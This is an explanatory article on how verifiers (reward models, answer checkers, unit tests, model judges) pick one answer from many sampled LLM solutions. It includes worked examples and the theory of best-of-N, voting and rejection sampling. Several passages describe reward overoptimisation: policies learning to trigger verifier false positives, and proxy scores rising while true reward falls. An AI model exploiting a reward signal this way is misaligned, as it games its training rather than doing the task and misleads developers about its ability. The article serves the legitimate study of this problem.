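# Choosing among sampled solutions with reward models and answer checks: when verifiers help and when they mislead

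## How one answer is chosen from many samples

A language model writes a solution one word or word fragment at a time, drawing each at random from a set of likely continuations, so it may produce one right and one wrong solution to the same problem. Developers use this variation by drawing many solutions, or samples, and then either submitting one of them or training the model further on the good ones. Both uses require a verifier, which is anything that tells good samples from bad by scoring a candidate solution or by accepting or rejecting it. The model that wrote the candidates is called the generator, or the policy when developers are training it.

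### One problem, eight samples

Suppose a generator writes eight solutions to this problem: how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both? There are 33 multiples of 3, 20 multiples of 5, and 6 multiples of 15, which are divisible by both, so the correct answer is (33 − 6) + (20 − 6) = 41. A reward model, which is a second trained model that rates how good a solution looks, gives each solution a score between 0 and 1. The samples and scores below are fictional.

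| Sample | How the solution counts | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Overlooks "but not by both": 33 + 20 − 6 | 47 | 0.2 |
| B | Same oversight as A | 47 | 0.3 |
| C | Same oversight as A | 47 | 0.2 |
| D | Forgets the multiples of 15: 33 + 20 | 53 | 0.8 |
| E | Same slip as D | 53 | 0.7 |
| F | Subtracts the multiples of 15 three times: 53 − 18 | 35 | 0.9 |
| G | Sound: 27 + 14 | 41 | 0.6 |
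| H | Miscounts 34 multiples of 3 and 19 of 5, and the slips cancel: 34 + 19 − 12 | 41 | 0.5 |

Four common ways of choosing give four different answers.

A majority vote selects the most common final answer among the samples. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed this method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on a final answer more often than faulty ones do. The method requires no labels or second model, but a program must be able to tell whether final answers match, so in this form it cannot choose between two proofs.

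Best-of-N draws N samples and submits the one with the highest verifier score. From these eight samples, it submits F, so the submitted answer is 35.

A score-weighted vote adds up the scores of all samples that share an answer and picks the answer with the largest total. The two samples with 53 total 1.5, against 1.1 for 41, 0.9 for 35 and 0.7 for 47. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) then submit the best-scored solution among those with the winning answer, which would be D here. Weighting also helps when there are few samples. If there are only two and they disagree, a plain vote is tied, as *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) points out, and the scores break the tie.

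An answer checker is a program that compares a solution's final answer with a known correct one. It accepts G and H, rejects the other six, and so selects 41. H reached 41 through two miscounts, which can't be detected from its final answer.

### What each verifier works from

The answer checker did best because it had been given the correct answer. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write a reference-free reward as R(q, r), where q is the question and r the response, and a reference-based reward as R(q, gt, r), where gt is the ground truth, meaning the correct answer. The dataset supplies gt for training problems, but nobody has it for a new problem, and anyone who did would have no reason to draw samples.

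An answer checker can label any number of training samples and grade a benchmark after answers are chosen, but it cannot choose an answer to a question whose correct answer is unknown. That choice requires a learned verifier, a vote or a set of tests, each of which uses less information than the checker.

Even when the correct answer is known, the program has to find the final answer in a long response and treat 0.5, 1/2 and "one half" as the same number. According to *AutoVerifier* (2026), exact matching stops being enough as responses grow longer and more varied. Some developers therefore have a language model judge whether the response's answer is equivalent to the correct one.

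Code can be checked with unit tests, each of which runs a candidate program on a particular input and compares the output with the expected one. Tests can therefore check a new solution without a correct program to compare it to, but a program may pass every test and still fail on an input that the suite leaves out. Tests are also not always available when an answer is chosen. A software repository often comes with its own suite, while a programming contest keeps most of its test cases hidden. If there are inputs but no expected outputs, the choice can still be made by vote. The method in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) runs all the candidate programs on the same inputs, groups those whose outputs agree, and scores each program by that agreement.

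The asymmetry disappears for formal proofs. A proof checker such as the one in Lean, a language for writing machine-checkable mathematics, tests each step against the rules of logic and needs a formal statement of the theorem but no reference proof. This is about as close as practice comes to an oracle verifier, an ideal verifier that is never wrong, which researchers use as an upper bound. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) note in *Large Language Monkeys* that word problems in ordinary English have no such checker.

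Reward models can score solutions without a known answer because they are trained on problems where the answer was available. An outcome reward model trains on labels that show only whether the final answer was right, so an answer checker can produce its training data in bulk. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built their verifier this way in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, and they acknowledged the drawback that a solution like H goes into the training data as correct. A process reward model learns to score each reasoning step. Uesato and colleagues had people mark the first major mistake in a solution, which labels every step before it correct and every step from there on incorrect. H would be labeled incorrect from its opening count onward.

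A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so the step scores must be combined before solutions can be compared. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiply the scores and treat the product as the probability that every step is correct. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, use the lowest step score. The two rules can rank solutions differently. A solution with three steps scored 0.8 each has a product of 0.51 and a minimum of 0.8, while one with steps scored 0.95, 0.7 and 0.95 has a product of 0.63 and a minimum of 0.7. Multiplying therefore ranks the second solution higher despite its one doubtful step, while taking the minimum ranks the first higher.

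A model judge is a language model that reads a problem and a solution and writes a verdict. Like a reward model, it works without the correct answer, and a developer can use an existing model or train one for the purpose. To turn the verdict into a score, Lee and colleagues take the probability that the model would write "Yes", divide it by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", and average the result over several written assessments. *Critique to Verify* (2025) uses the fraction of critiques that are favourable, so four out of five gives a score of 0.8. Judges matter most where there is no final answer to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained one for proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. It lists the flaws it finds, then gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error.

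### Whether a correct sample exists, and whether it gets picked

In the example two of the eight samples had the right answer, and three of the four methods still missed it. Success has two parts, which Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes as a product:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(it is selected | it exists)

The first factor, averaged over a set of problems, is coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of N samples is correct. Many papers call it pass@N. It depends on the generator and on N, but not on the verifier. If each sample solves a given problem with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N samples is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which never falls as N grows.

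Researchers usually estimate coverage by drawing n samples, counting the c correct ones, and calculating the probability that a random subset of k samples includes at least one correct one. Brown and colleagues use the standard formula, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. For the eight samples above and k = 3, this gives 1 − 20/56, or about 0.64, compared with 0.25 for a single sample.

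Coverage is also the success rate that an oracle verifier would achieve, so the gap between coverage and actual success measures the loss from imperfect selection. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) isolates selection by counting only problems whose samples include both correct and incorrect solutions, since every selection method scores the same on the rest.

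In maths experiments, "correct" generally means that the final answer matches, so coverage figures count H along with G. Computing coverage or a verifier's error rates also requires known answers, so researchers measure a verifier on problems that have an answer key, even though they then rely on it for problems that have none.

### Ranking candidates and accepting them

Some verifiers return only a yes or no, and a cut-off turns any score into a yes or no. The true positive rate is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. With a cut-off of 0.45, the fictional reward model accepts D, E, F, G and H. On this problem, its true positive rate is 2 out of 2 and its false positive rate is 3 out of 6.

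The verifier helps if we submit one of the five accepted samples at random, which gives the right answer two times in five, compared with one in four when picking at random from all eight. Best-of-N uses the same scores but is certain to fail, because F has the highest score and is wrong. Raising the cut-off to 0.85 makes random selection fail too, because only F is left. Drawing more samples helps an accept-or-reject verifier only up to its precision ceiling, the highest success rate that further sampling can reach while the verifier still accepts some wrong candidates.

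Scores can also rank candidates correctly but fail with a fixed cut-off. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the example of a correct step scored 0.85 and a subtly wrong one scored 0.80. The ranking is right, but a cut-off of 0.5 accepts both. Similarly, if all eight scores in the table were divided by ten, best-of-N would still submit F, but a cut-off of 0.45 would reject everything.

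A weighted vote depends on the size of the scores, whereas best-of-N uses only their order. Adding 1 to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but it raises the total for 47 to 3.7 and the total for 53 to 3.5, so the weighted vote switches to 47.

A good score on one kind of test is weak evidence of performance on another. *FUSE* (2026) notes that a verifier's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct candidates it accepts and the share of wrong candidates it rejects, does not determine how often it selects a correct answer. Benchmarks for reward models have mostly compared the scores of two responses. Yan and colleagues instead test whether a verifier that has the reference answer can judge a single response right or wrong, because that is the task it performs in training.

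### Three uses of a verdict

The most direct use of a verifier is to choose an answer at test time, when a user is waiting for one. The generator does not change, and a mistake by the verifier leads to one wrong answer. The verifier's scores can also be used to decide whether to answer at all. *Critique to Verify* averages the scores of all samples that gave the winning answer and returns no answer if the average is below a threshold. In the example, 53 wins the weighted vote with an average score of 0.75, so with a threshold of 0.8 the system would have returned no answer.

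Verdicts can also filter samples for fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. The developer draws many solutions to problems with known answers, keeps those that pass, and trains the generator to imitate them. Lightman and colleagues did this once, and only to teach a model to write its solutions line by line. Uesato and colleagues repeated the cycle, drawing new samples from the improved model each time. They compared two filters, an answer checker and the top score from a reward model. On the eight samples, the checker would keep G and H, including their miscounts, and the reward model would keep F. Small choices in the checking program matter here too. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) stresses that how the program extracts and normalises answers, and what it does with unreadable output, determines which samples become training data.

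In reinforcement learning, the verifier's verdict serves as the reward. The policy produces samples, the verifier assigns each a number, and the training algorithm makes high-reward samples more likely and low-reward samples less likely, whereas a filter only discards the failures. When the reward comes from an automatic check, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Hard2Verify* (2025) points out that it requires problems whose solutions a program can check against a known ground truth. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the usual arrangement, in which a program compares the final answer with the reference or runs submitted code against test cases. The algorithm then subtracts the problem's average reward from each sample's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the checker gives G and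 H a reward of 1 and the rest 0, the other six samples each get −0.58, while G and H each get +1.73 and are therefore encouraged equally. If the reward model's scores are used as the reward instead, the average is 0.525, so training pushes F up the most, followed by D and E, pushes G up slightly, and pushes H down.

The proxy reward is the score the verifier gives, and the true reward is what its designer wanted to measure. At test time, a gap between them produces isolated wrong answers. In training, the gap can keep growing, because the policy changes to favour whatever earns reward. An exploitable error is a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger. Overoptimisation is raising the proxy reward so far that the true reward falls. Best-of-N search with enough samples can also cause this, even without training.

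## What theory predicts about selecting with an imperfect verifier

The success rate of selection depends on the generator's solve rate, the verifier's error rates and the number of samples. For simple selection rules, a short calculation gives it exactly. Extra samples have very different effects depending on whether the verifier ranks candidates or accepts and rejects them.

### Accepting or rejecting each candidate

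Take one problem that the generator solves with probability p on each try. The verifier has a true positive rate of τ and a false positive rate of f. The system draws N samples and submits one of the accepted ones at random. If the verifier accepts none, the attempt counts as a failure. Iyengar derives the success rate from two probabilities for a single sample:

a = τp, the probability that the sample is correct and the verifier accepts it

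s = a + f(1 − p), the probability that the verifier accepts it, correct or not

The verifier rejects all N samples with probability (1 − s)^N, so the system has something to submit with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Any accepted sample is correct with probability a/s. The samples are independent and alike, so choosing among the accepted ones at random leaves that probability unchanged. Multiplying the two gives

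P(success) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, (1 − s)^N shrinks toward zero and success approaches a/s, the precision ceiling. The table gives results for a verifier with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1 on an easier and a harder problem.

| Solve rate p | Coverage, N = 10 | Success, N = 10 | Coverage, N = 100 | Success, N = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
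| 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

On the harder problem, a hundred samples usually include a correct one, yet the system submits a wrong answer about five times in six. At the ceiling, the odds of a correct submission are the generator's odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by τ/f, which is 9 for this verifier. Odds of 1 to 4 on the easier problem therefore become 9 to 4, while odds of 1 to 49 on the harder one become only 9 to 49. The verifier multiplies the success rate by more on the harder problem, but the initial rate is so low that most submissions are still wrong. To reach a ceiling of 0.69 there, the verifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.8%.

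On hard problems, false positives matter much more than missed correct answers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier by Youden's index, τ − f. In the notation above, the paper's failure rate for a system that keeps sampling until the verifier accepts something is (1 − p)(1 − (p/s)(τ − f)). The index alone does not determine this rate, because s also depends on f. A verifier with τ = 0.805 and f = 0.005 has the same index of 0.8 as the one in the table, but its ceiling at p = 0.02 is 0.77. The warning in *FUSE* about balanced accuracy follows from the same arithmetic, because balanced accuracy is (1 + τ − f)/2 and so depends only on the index.

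Tests with few samples can hide the limit that false positives place on the success rate. Iyengar proves that false positives lower this rate by at most N × f(1 − p), where N is the number of samples, p is the chance that a sample is correct, and f is the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong one. This loss is negligible when N is small. Suppose that p and f are both 0.001 and that the verifier accepts every correct answer. With ten samples, the success rate is 0.0099, against 0.0100 for an oracle verifier. With 10,000 samples, the oracle succeeds almost every time and this verifier succeeds half the time. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already questioned whether a system could simply resample until something passes, since unit tests and model judges both accept some wrong solutions.

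### Hard and easy problems in one benchmark

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and applying it to a benchmark's average solve rate overestimates the ceiling. Suppose each sample has a 40% chance of being correct on half the problems and no chance on the other half. The average solve rate is 0.2, and the formula then gives a ceiling of 0.69 with the verifier in the table. The actual ceilings are 0.86 for the first half and 0 for the second, which average 0.43.

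*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) measures the size of this effect. A model with 1 billion parameters wrote 32 solutions to each of 512 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 20.9% of the solutions were correct. Hou then randomly flipped a chosen fraction of an accurate answer checker's verdicts. Flipping 10% creates a verifier with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1. At a solve rate of 0.209, the formula gives a ceiling of 0.70, but best-of-32 scored 0.531. With 30% flipped, the formula gives 0.38, and best-of-32 scored 0.287. With half flipped, the verdicts carry no information, and best-of-32 scored 0.211. A majority vote over the same samples, which needs no verifier, scored 0.455, higher than best-of-32 with 30% of the verdicts flipped.

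Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that any spread of difficulty also lowers a benchmark's coverage below 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the average solve rate and N is the number of samples. The gap is large in Iyengar's example from MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average solve rate of 27%, which would give 96% coverage with ten samples if all problems were equally hard. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

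Iyengar's formula assumes that samples and their verdicts are independent within a problem. Separate draws from one model at fixed settings should satisfy this, and Bay and Yearick found almost no dependence within problems in released sampling logs. Samples are more alike when they share a long opening passage, as in a search that branches from a promising start, or when they revise earlier attempts. Iyengar warns that near-duplicate candidates may bias the predictions, especially at large N. The error rates also depend on both the generator and the verifier, so they need to be measured again for a new generator that makes different mistakes.

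A majority vote can fail even when the samples are independent. If each sample has a 30% chance of being right and a 35% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, a vote over thousands of samples will almost always be wrong. Bay and Yearick show that voting accuracy can fall as the number of samples grows, and that it levels off at the share of problems whose most common answer is correct.

### Asking a judge more than once

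A model judge can give different verdicts on the same candidate, so a developer might ask it several times and take the majority. If the judge's errors were independent from call to call, a majority of three would reduce a false positive rate of 0.1 to 0.028 and raise a true positive rate of 0.9 to 0.972. The ceiling at p = 0.02 would then rise from 0.16 to 0.41.

But an answer that fools a judge once will often fool it again. Iyengar therefore gives every candidate its own acceptance probability and assumes that calls are independent only once that probability is fixed. Let T_k and F_k be the true and false positive rates of a majority of k calls, with k odd. The ceiling depends on the ratio of the two, so k calls lower it compared with one call exactly when

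F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

In words, asking again lowers precision if it multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies true ones.

In Iyengar's example, the judge accepts each of the more persuasive 60% of wrong answers on 75% of calls, and each of the other 40% on 5% of calls. A single call therefore has a false positive rate of 0.47. With unlimited calls, a majority vote accepts all of the more persuasive wrong answers and rejects the rest, so the rate rises to 0.60. Suppose also that the judge always accepts 90% of correct answers and always rejects the other 10%, so the true positive rate stays at 0.9 however many calls are made. At p = 0.4, the ceiling then falls from 0.561 with one call to 0.500 with unlimited calls.

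A higher false positive rate alone does not cause this. If the judge instead accepts each correct answer on 60% of calls, a majority vote over enough calls accepts all of them, and the ceiling rises from 0.460 to 0.526 even though false positives increase by as much as before. Pooled verdicts from eight real judges met the harmful condition on competition maths problems but not on graduate-level science questions.

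### Submitting the top score

Best-of-N has no cut-off. As N grows, the winning score climbs towards the top of the range, so what matters is how often candidates at the very top are correct. Consider a fictional reward model whose scores on one problem fall into three bands:

| Score band | Share of all samples | Share of the band that is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 69% | 5% |
| Middle | 30% | 80% |
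| Top | 1% | 10% |

The scores are informative overall, since a sample from the middle band is sixteen times as likely to be correct as one from the low band. But the top band contains a rare kind of wrong answer that the reward model scores too highly. Iyengar calculates the success rate by multiplying the chance that each band is the highest one with a sample in it by the share of that band that is correct, then adding the results. The success rate is 28% for one sample, 71% for best-of-10, 36% for best-of-100, and 10% for best-of-1,000. It falls after best-of-10 because ten samples seldom include one from the top band, while a thousand almost always do.

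*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) generalises this to continuous scores. Of N samples, about Np are correct and N(1 − p) are wrong, and best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from one sample to two raises accuracy if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. With very many samples, accuracy depends only on the upper tails of the two score distributions, that is, on how quickly extremely high scores become rare. Accuracy can therefore rise or fall at first, and either rise or fall later, which gives four patterns. The right-hand column gives the conditions for each when both sets of scores are normally distributed.

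| Accuracy at first | Accuracy with many samples | Condition for normal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Approaches 1 | Correct answers have the higher mean and at least as much spread |
| Falls | Approaches 1 | Correct answers have the lower mean but more spread |
| Rises | Approaches 0 | Correct answers have the higher mean but less spread |
| Falls | Approaches 0 | Correct answers have the lower mean and no more spread |

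A rise followed by a fall is the most dangerous pattern, because a small trial would encourage the developer to draw more samples. It happens when correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n), where log is the natural logarithm. Write μc and σc for correct answers, and μw and σw for wrong ones. The advantage in the mean stays fixed as n grows, while the advantage in spread keeps growing. Setting the two maxima equal and solving for n gives the crossover:

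n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

For a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.4, this is exp(1/0.32), or about 23 samples. The result is sensitive to both inputs. Doubling the mean gap to 2 raises it to about 270,000.

Yano and colleagues present n* as a scale, not as the exact best number of samples. The formula leaves out the solve rate, and √(2 log n) overstates the maximum for small samples, giving 3.0 standard deviations for 100 draws when the true average is 2.5. In the example, if half the samples are correct, the average maxima actually meet at about 100 samples of each kind. But accuracy has fallen to roughly one half by then, so it peaks earlier. These errors have opposite effects, which may be why n* was close to the best budget in the paper's tests on synthetic data.

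Even when correct answers have the stronger tail, the failure rate falls slowly with more samples if the reward model is imperfect. With an oracle verifier, the failure rate falls exponentially. At p = 0.2, it is 11% for ten samples and about two in ten billion for a hundred. For normal scores with σc larger than σw, Yano and colleagues find that the failure rate falls roughly as n to the power −((σc/σw)² − 1), apart from factors that change more slowly. If the scores of correct answers have 1.2 times the spread of those of wrong ones, the exponent is −0.44. Ignoring the slower factors, ten times as many samples then cut failures by a factor of only 2.8.

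The analysis assumes independent samples and continuous scores. But many reward models and judges have a maximum score, and several candidates may tie at it. Accuracy then settles at the share of top-scoring candidates that are correct, which may be anywhere between 0 and 1.

### Stopping before the decline

Computing the crossover requires the means and spreads of the scores for correct and wrong answers, but at test time nobody knows which answers are correct. Yano and colleagues therefore fit two overlapping bell curves to the scores for a problem and treat the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. Their rule stops sampling once the curve with the lower mean is wider and the number of samples has reached the estimated crossover. It never stops before 32 samples, because the approximation is unreliable with very few samples. In the example with a crossover of 23, it would stop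 at 32 if the fit were accurate.

The labels on the two curves are a guess, and they are wrong when wrong answers have the higher average score, as they did in 11% of the problem instances in the paper's check. If the wrong answers' scores also vary more, the rule does not trigger and best-of-N keeps getting worse. If their scores vary less, the rule may stop early on a problem where more samples would eventually have helped.

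The rule was tested on stored samples scored by a reward model for which declines in accuracy were especially common. It beat ordinary best-of-N on the problems where accuracy fell with more samples, and it used fewer samples. It brought no improvement where accuracy kept rising, which is expected because the rule can only stop sampling early.

### What the ROC curve determines

The bands and bell curves are special cases of a more general description, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off. A stricter cut-off accepts fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, so the curve runs from the strictest cut-offs at the bottom left, where the false positive rate is 0, to the loosest at the top right, where both rates are 1. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that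 if the samples are independent, the solve rate and this curve together determine the accuracy of best-of-N on a given problem.

Unlike best-of-N, rejection sampling draws one sample at a time and submits the first to reach a fixed cut-off. Because it continues until it accepts a sample, its accuracy is a/s, the fraction of accepted samples that are correct, and it needs 1/s samples on average. With the earlier verifier (τ = 0.9, f = 0.1) and p = 0.2, it is right 69% of the time and uses 3.8 samples on average. Best-of-4, with ties broken at random, is right only 49% of the time. It draws all four samples even when the first is acceptable, whereas rejection sampling would stop there and can draw more than four when the early samples are rejected.

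Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N with the same average compute whenever the verifier's ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. But with rejection sampling, a developer can't fix the number of samples in advance, and drawing them one after another is slow.

The advantage disappears as the budget grows. If rejection sampling uses ever stricter cut-offs, both methods approach the same accuracy:

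limit = mp / (mp + 1 − p)

Here m is the slope of the ROC curve at the bottom-left corner. It measures how fast the share of correct answers above the cut-off grows relative to the share of wrong ones as the cut-off falls from the highest score. The yes-or-no verifier has m = 9, which again gives a ceiling of 0.69. If some correct answers outscore every wrong one, the curve starts above the corner and the limit is 1.

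In the three-band example, the ROC curve starts with a slope of 0.29, which gives the limit of 0.10, and then steepens to about 10 in the middle band. This steepening means the curve is not concave, and Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-N can lose accuracy with more samples only in that case. The curve is also not concave when scores are normally distributed with more spread among wrong answers than right ones, because nearly every candidate with an extremely high score is wrong.

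Results with few samples depend on other parts of the curve. The gain from one sample to two depends only on p and the area under the curve, which equals the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. A small region in the corner hardly affects that area, but it determines the result once there are enough samples. If every sample in the top band were correct, instead of one in ten, best-of-3 would improve from 0.53 to 0.56, a difference that a small trial could easily miss, while best-of-1,000 would improve from 0.10 to almost 1.

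Dorner and colleagues generalize this. For any verifier whose best-of-N accuracy has a limit below 1, and any finite range of sample counts, there are other verifiers that match its accuracy as closely as desired throughout that range but whose accuracy approaches 0 or 1 as N grows. Knowing that the curve is concave rules out a decline but still gives no useful upper bound.

They checked their predictions on individual questions by drawing 1,000 responses, estimating the ROC curve from them and simulating both methods. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers performed almost identically with up to three samples and then diverged. Across the full GSM8K test set, a verifier with 4 billion parameters performed as well as one with 32 billion when there were few samples per question, but worse when there were more. A developer who compared the two using only a few samples per question would have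 seen no reason to choose the larger one.

### Coverage and pessimistic selection

Developers rarely have a ROC curve for each problem and may know only a reward model's average error. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) work out what guarantees are possible when only that error is known. They define the error ε² as the average squared difference between predicted and true reward over the generator's samples.

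Their result also depends on a coverage coefficient C, which compares the generator with some better policy π* and is different from pass@N. C is the average, over responses sampled from π*, of the probability that π* writes the response divided by the probability that the generator does. If π* is the generator restricted to its correct answers, this ratio is always 1/p, where p is the solve rate, so C is 5 when p is 0.2 and 50 when p is 0.02.

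For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the true reward from best-of-N falls short of that from π* by at most about

C/N + √(N × ε²)

The term C/N shrinks because more samples are more likely to include a good response. The term √(N × ε²) grows because best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely as under the generator. A reward model may have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong about a response that appears once in a thousand samples, and best-of-1,000 has a good chance of finding that response. With C = 5 and ε² = 0.0001, the bound is 0.53 for ten samples, 0.16 for 63 and 0.32 for a thousand.

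These are worst cases, and a particular reward model may do much better. But Huang and colleagues construct problems on which best-of-N loses reward at the rate √(N × ε²). They also prove that no selection method can guarantee a shortfall much below √(C × ε²), which is 0.02 in this example.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, comes close to that minimum. It relies less on the highest scores, in three steps:

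1. Draw N samples and find a threshold λ such that the average amount by which scores exceed λ, counting scores below it as zero, equals a chosen number β.
2. Give each response a weight equal to its score minus λ, or zero if the score is below λ.
3. Draw fresh samples, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and submit the first one accepted. If none is accepted, submit one further sample unchecked.

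For the eight scored samples in the opening example, β = 0.2 gives λ = 0.38. Best-of-8 always submits F, the wrong solution with the top score. If fresh samples had the same mix of scores, the pessimistic method would submit a solution like F about a third of the time and a correct one 21% of the time, slightly less often than random choice would. Pessimism limits the damage from an overrated answer, but it does not correct for a reward model that ranks most of the candidates badly.

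A larger β makes the pessimistic method choose more evenly among the samples instead of favouring high scores. For any fixed β, the guarantee holds however large N becomes, so a developer can draw more samples without risking a collapse in performance. Performance may still fall slightly if it starts above the guaranteed level. The best β depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown. On GSM8K, with one openly available reward model, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the pessimistic method's accuracy did not decline.

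Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute how strongly this counts against best-of-N. They point out that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better than the pessimistic method or needed fewer samples. It is also optimal in theory when answers are simply right or wrong.

They also object to measuring the reward model's error by squared error, because it depends on the size of the scores and best-of-N uses only their order. They instead measure how often the reward model and the true reward rank two responses differently, and judge a selection method by how often its choice beats a fresh sample from the generator. By this standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for graded rewards as well. Its performance can still decline when N is too large, so they propose a simpler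 penalty for departing from the generator's distribution, with a guarantee that does not weaken as N grows.

For maths and code, then, pessimism is attractive mainly because nobody has to find the right N for each problem. Setting N too low may also lose less reward than expected. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses a simple model in which true rewards follow a bell curve. In this model, even perfect selection from N samples gains at most √(2 log N) standard deviations on average, which is 2.1 for ten samples and 3.7 for a thousand.

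### The same scores under two rules

The three-band reward model can also work as an accept-or-reject verifier. Suppose the system accepts any sample in the middle or top band and submits one of the accepted samples at random.

| Samples | Best-of-N | Random choice among accepted samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.78 |

With one sample, the cut-off does slightly worse because it sometimes rejects a correct answer and leaves nothing to submit. With many samples, the overrated answers in the top band are still a small minority of the accepted answers, so they reduce accuracy only slightly.

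This protection lasts only while the cut-off is fixed. If the developer raises it until only the top band passes, accuracy falls to 0.10 here too. With a fixed cut-off and independent samples, the chance of success on a problem can level off as N grows, but it never falls. It can fall with top-score selection if wrong answers are overrepresented among the very highest scores. That depends on the reward model, and the most direct way to check is to increase N in an experiment where the true reward is known.

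## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Researchers can detect a decline in best-of-N as they draw more samples only if someone can judge the selected answers, and for open-ended writing the judges are usually people. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early test in which researchers trained several policies against one reward model, some lightly and some heavily, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. Each amount of training tested this way requires new human judgements, so testing many is expensive.

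### A large model in place of the labellers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that cost by replacing the labellers with a model. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The policy writes two responses to each prompt.
2. A large reward model, which they call the gold model, scores both, and the researchers label the higher-scoring response as preferred.
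3. A smaller reward model, the proxy, trains on these labels without seeing the gold scores.
4. The researchers select responses with the proxy, or train the policy on its scores, and record both scores as they select harder.

The gold score is the true reward by definition, so measuring it takes only computing time. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The policy, with 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments, answered general written instructions. All these models belonged to the GPT-3 family, which is now several generations old. The researchers generated 100,000 comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and ran best-of-N with up to 60,000 samples.

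One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single prompts are erratic, and the gold score on this one later recovered. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose smoothly and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

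### Measuring how hard a method selects

To put best-of-N and reinforcement learning on one axis, Gao and colleagues measured how far each had moved the policy from its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, between a new policy π and the initial policy π₀ is

KL = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)), over responses y drawn from π

It is zero if the two policies are identical. If every response that the new policy writes is ten times as likely as before, the KL is log 10, or 2.3. Best-of-N counts as a new policy too, because it makes high-scoring responses more likely. A response that outscores a fraction u of all samples becomes N × u^(N−1) times as likely, and averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected responses gives

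KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This is 3.6 for N = 100, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000.

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove that the formula, which researchers long treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the true KL. The bound is close when no single response is likely to appear twice among the N samples, which is a reasonable assumption for long texts. If a model can give only two answers, each with probability one half, the true KL never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

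### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score follows a simple function of d, the square root of the KL. With R as the gain over the initial policy, the curves are

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

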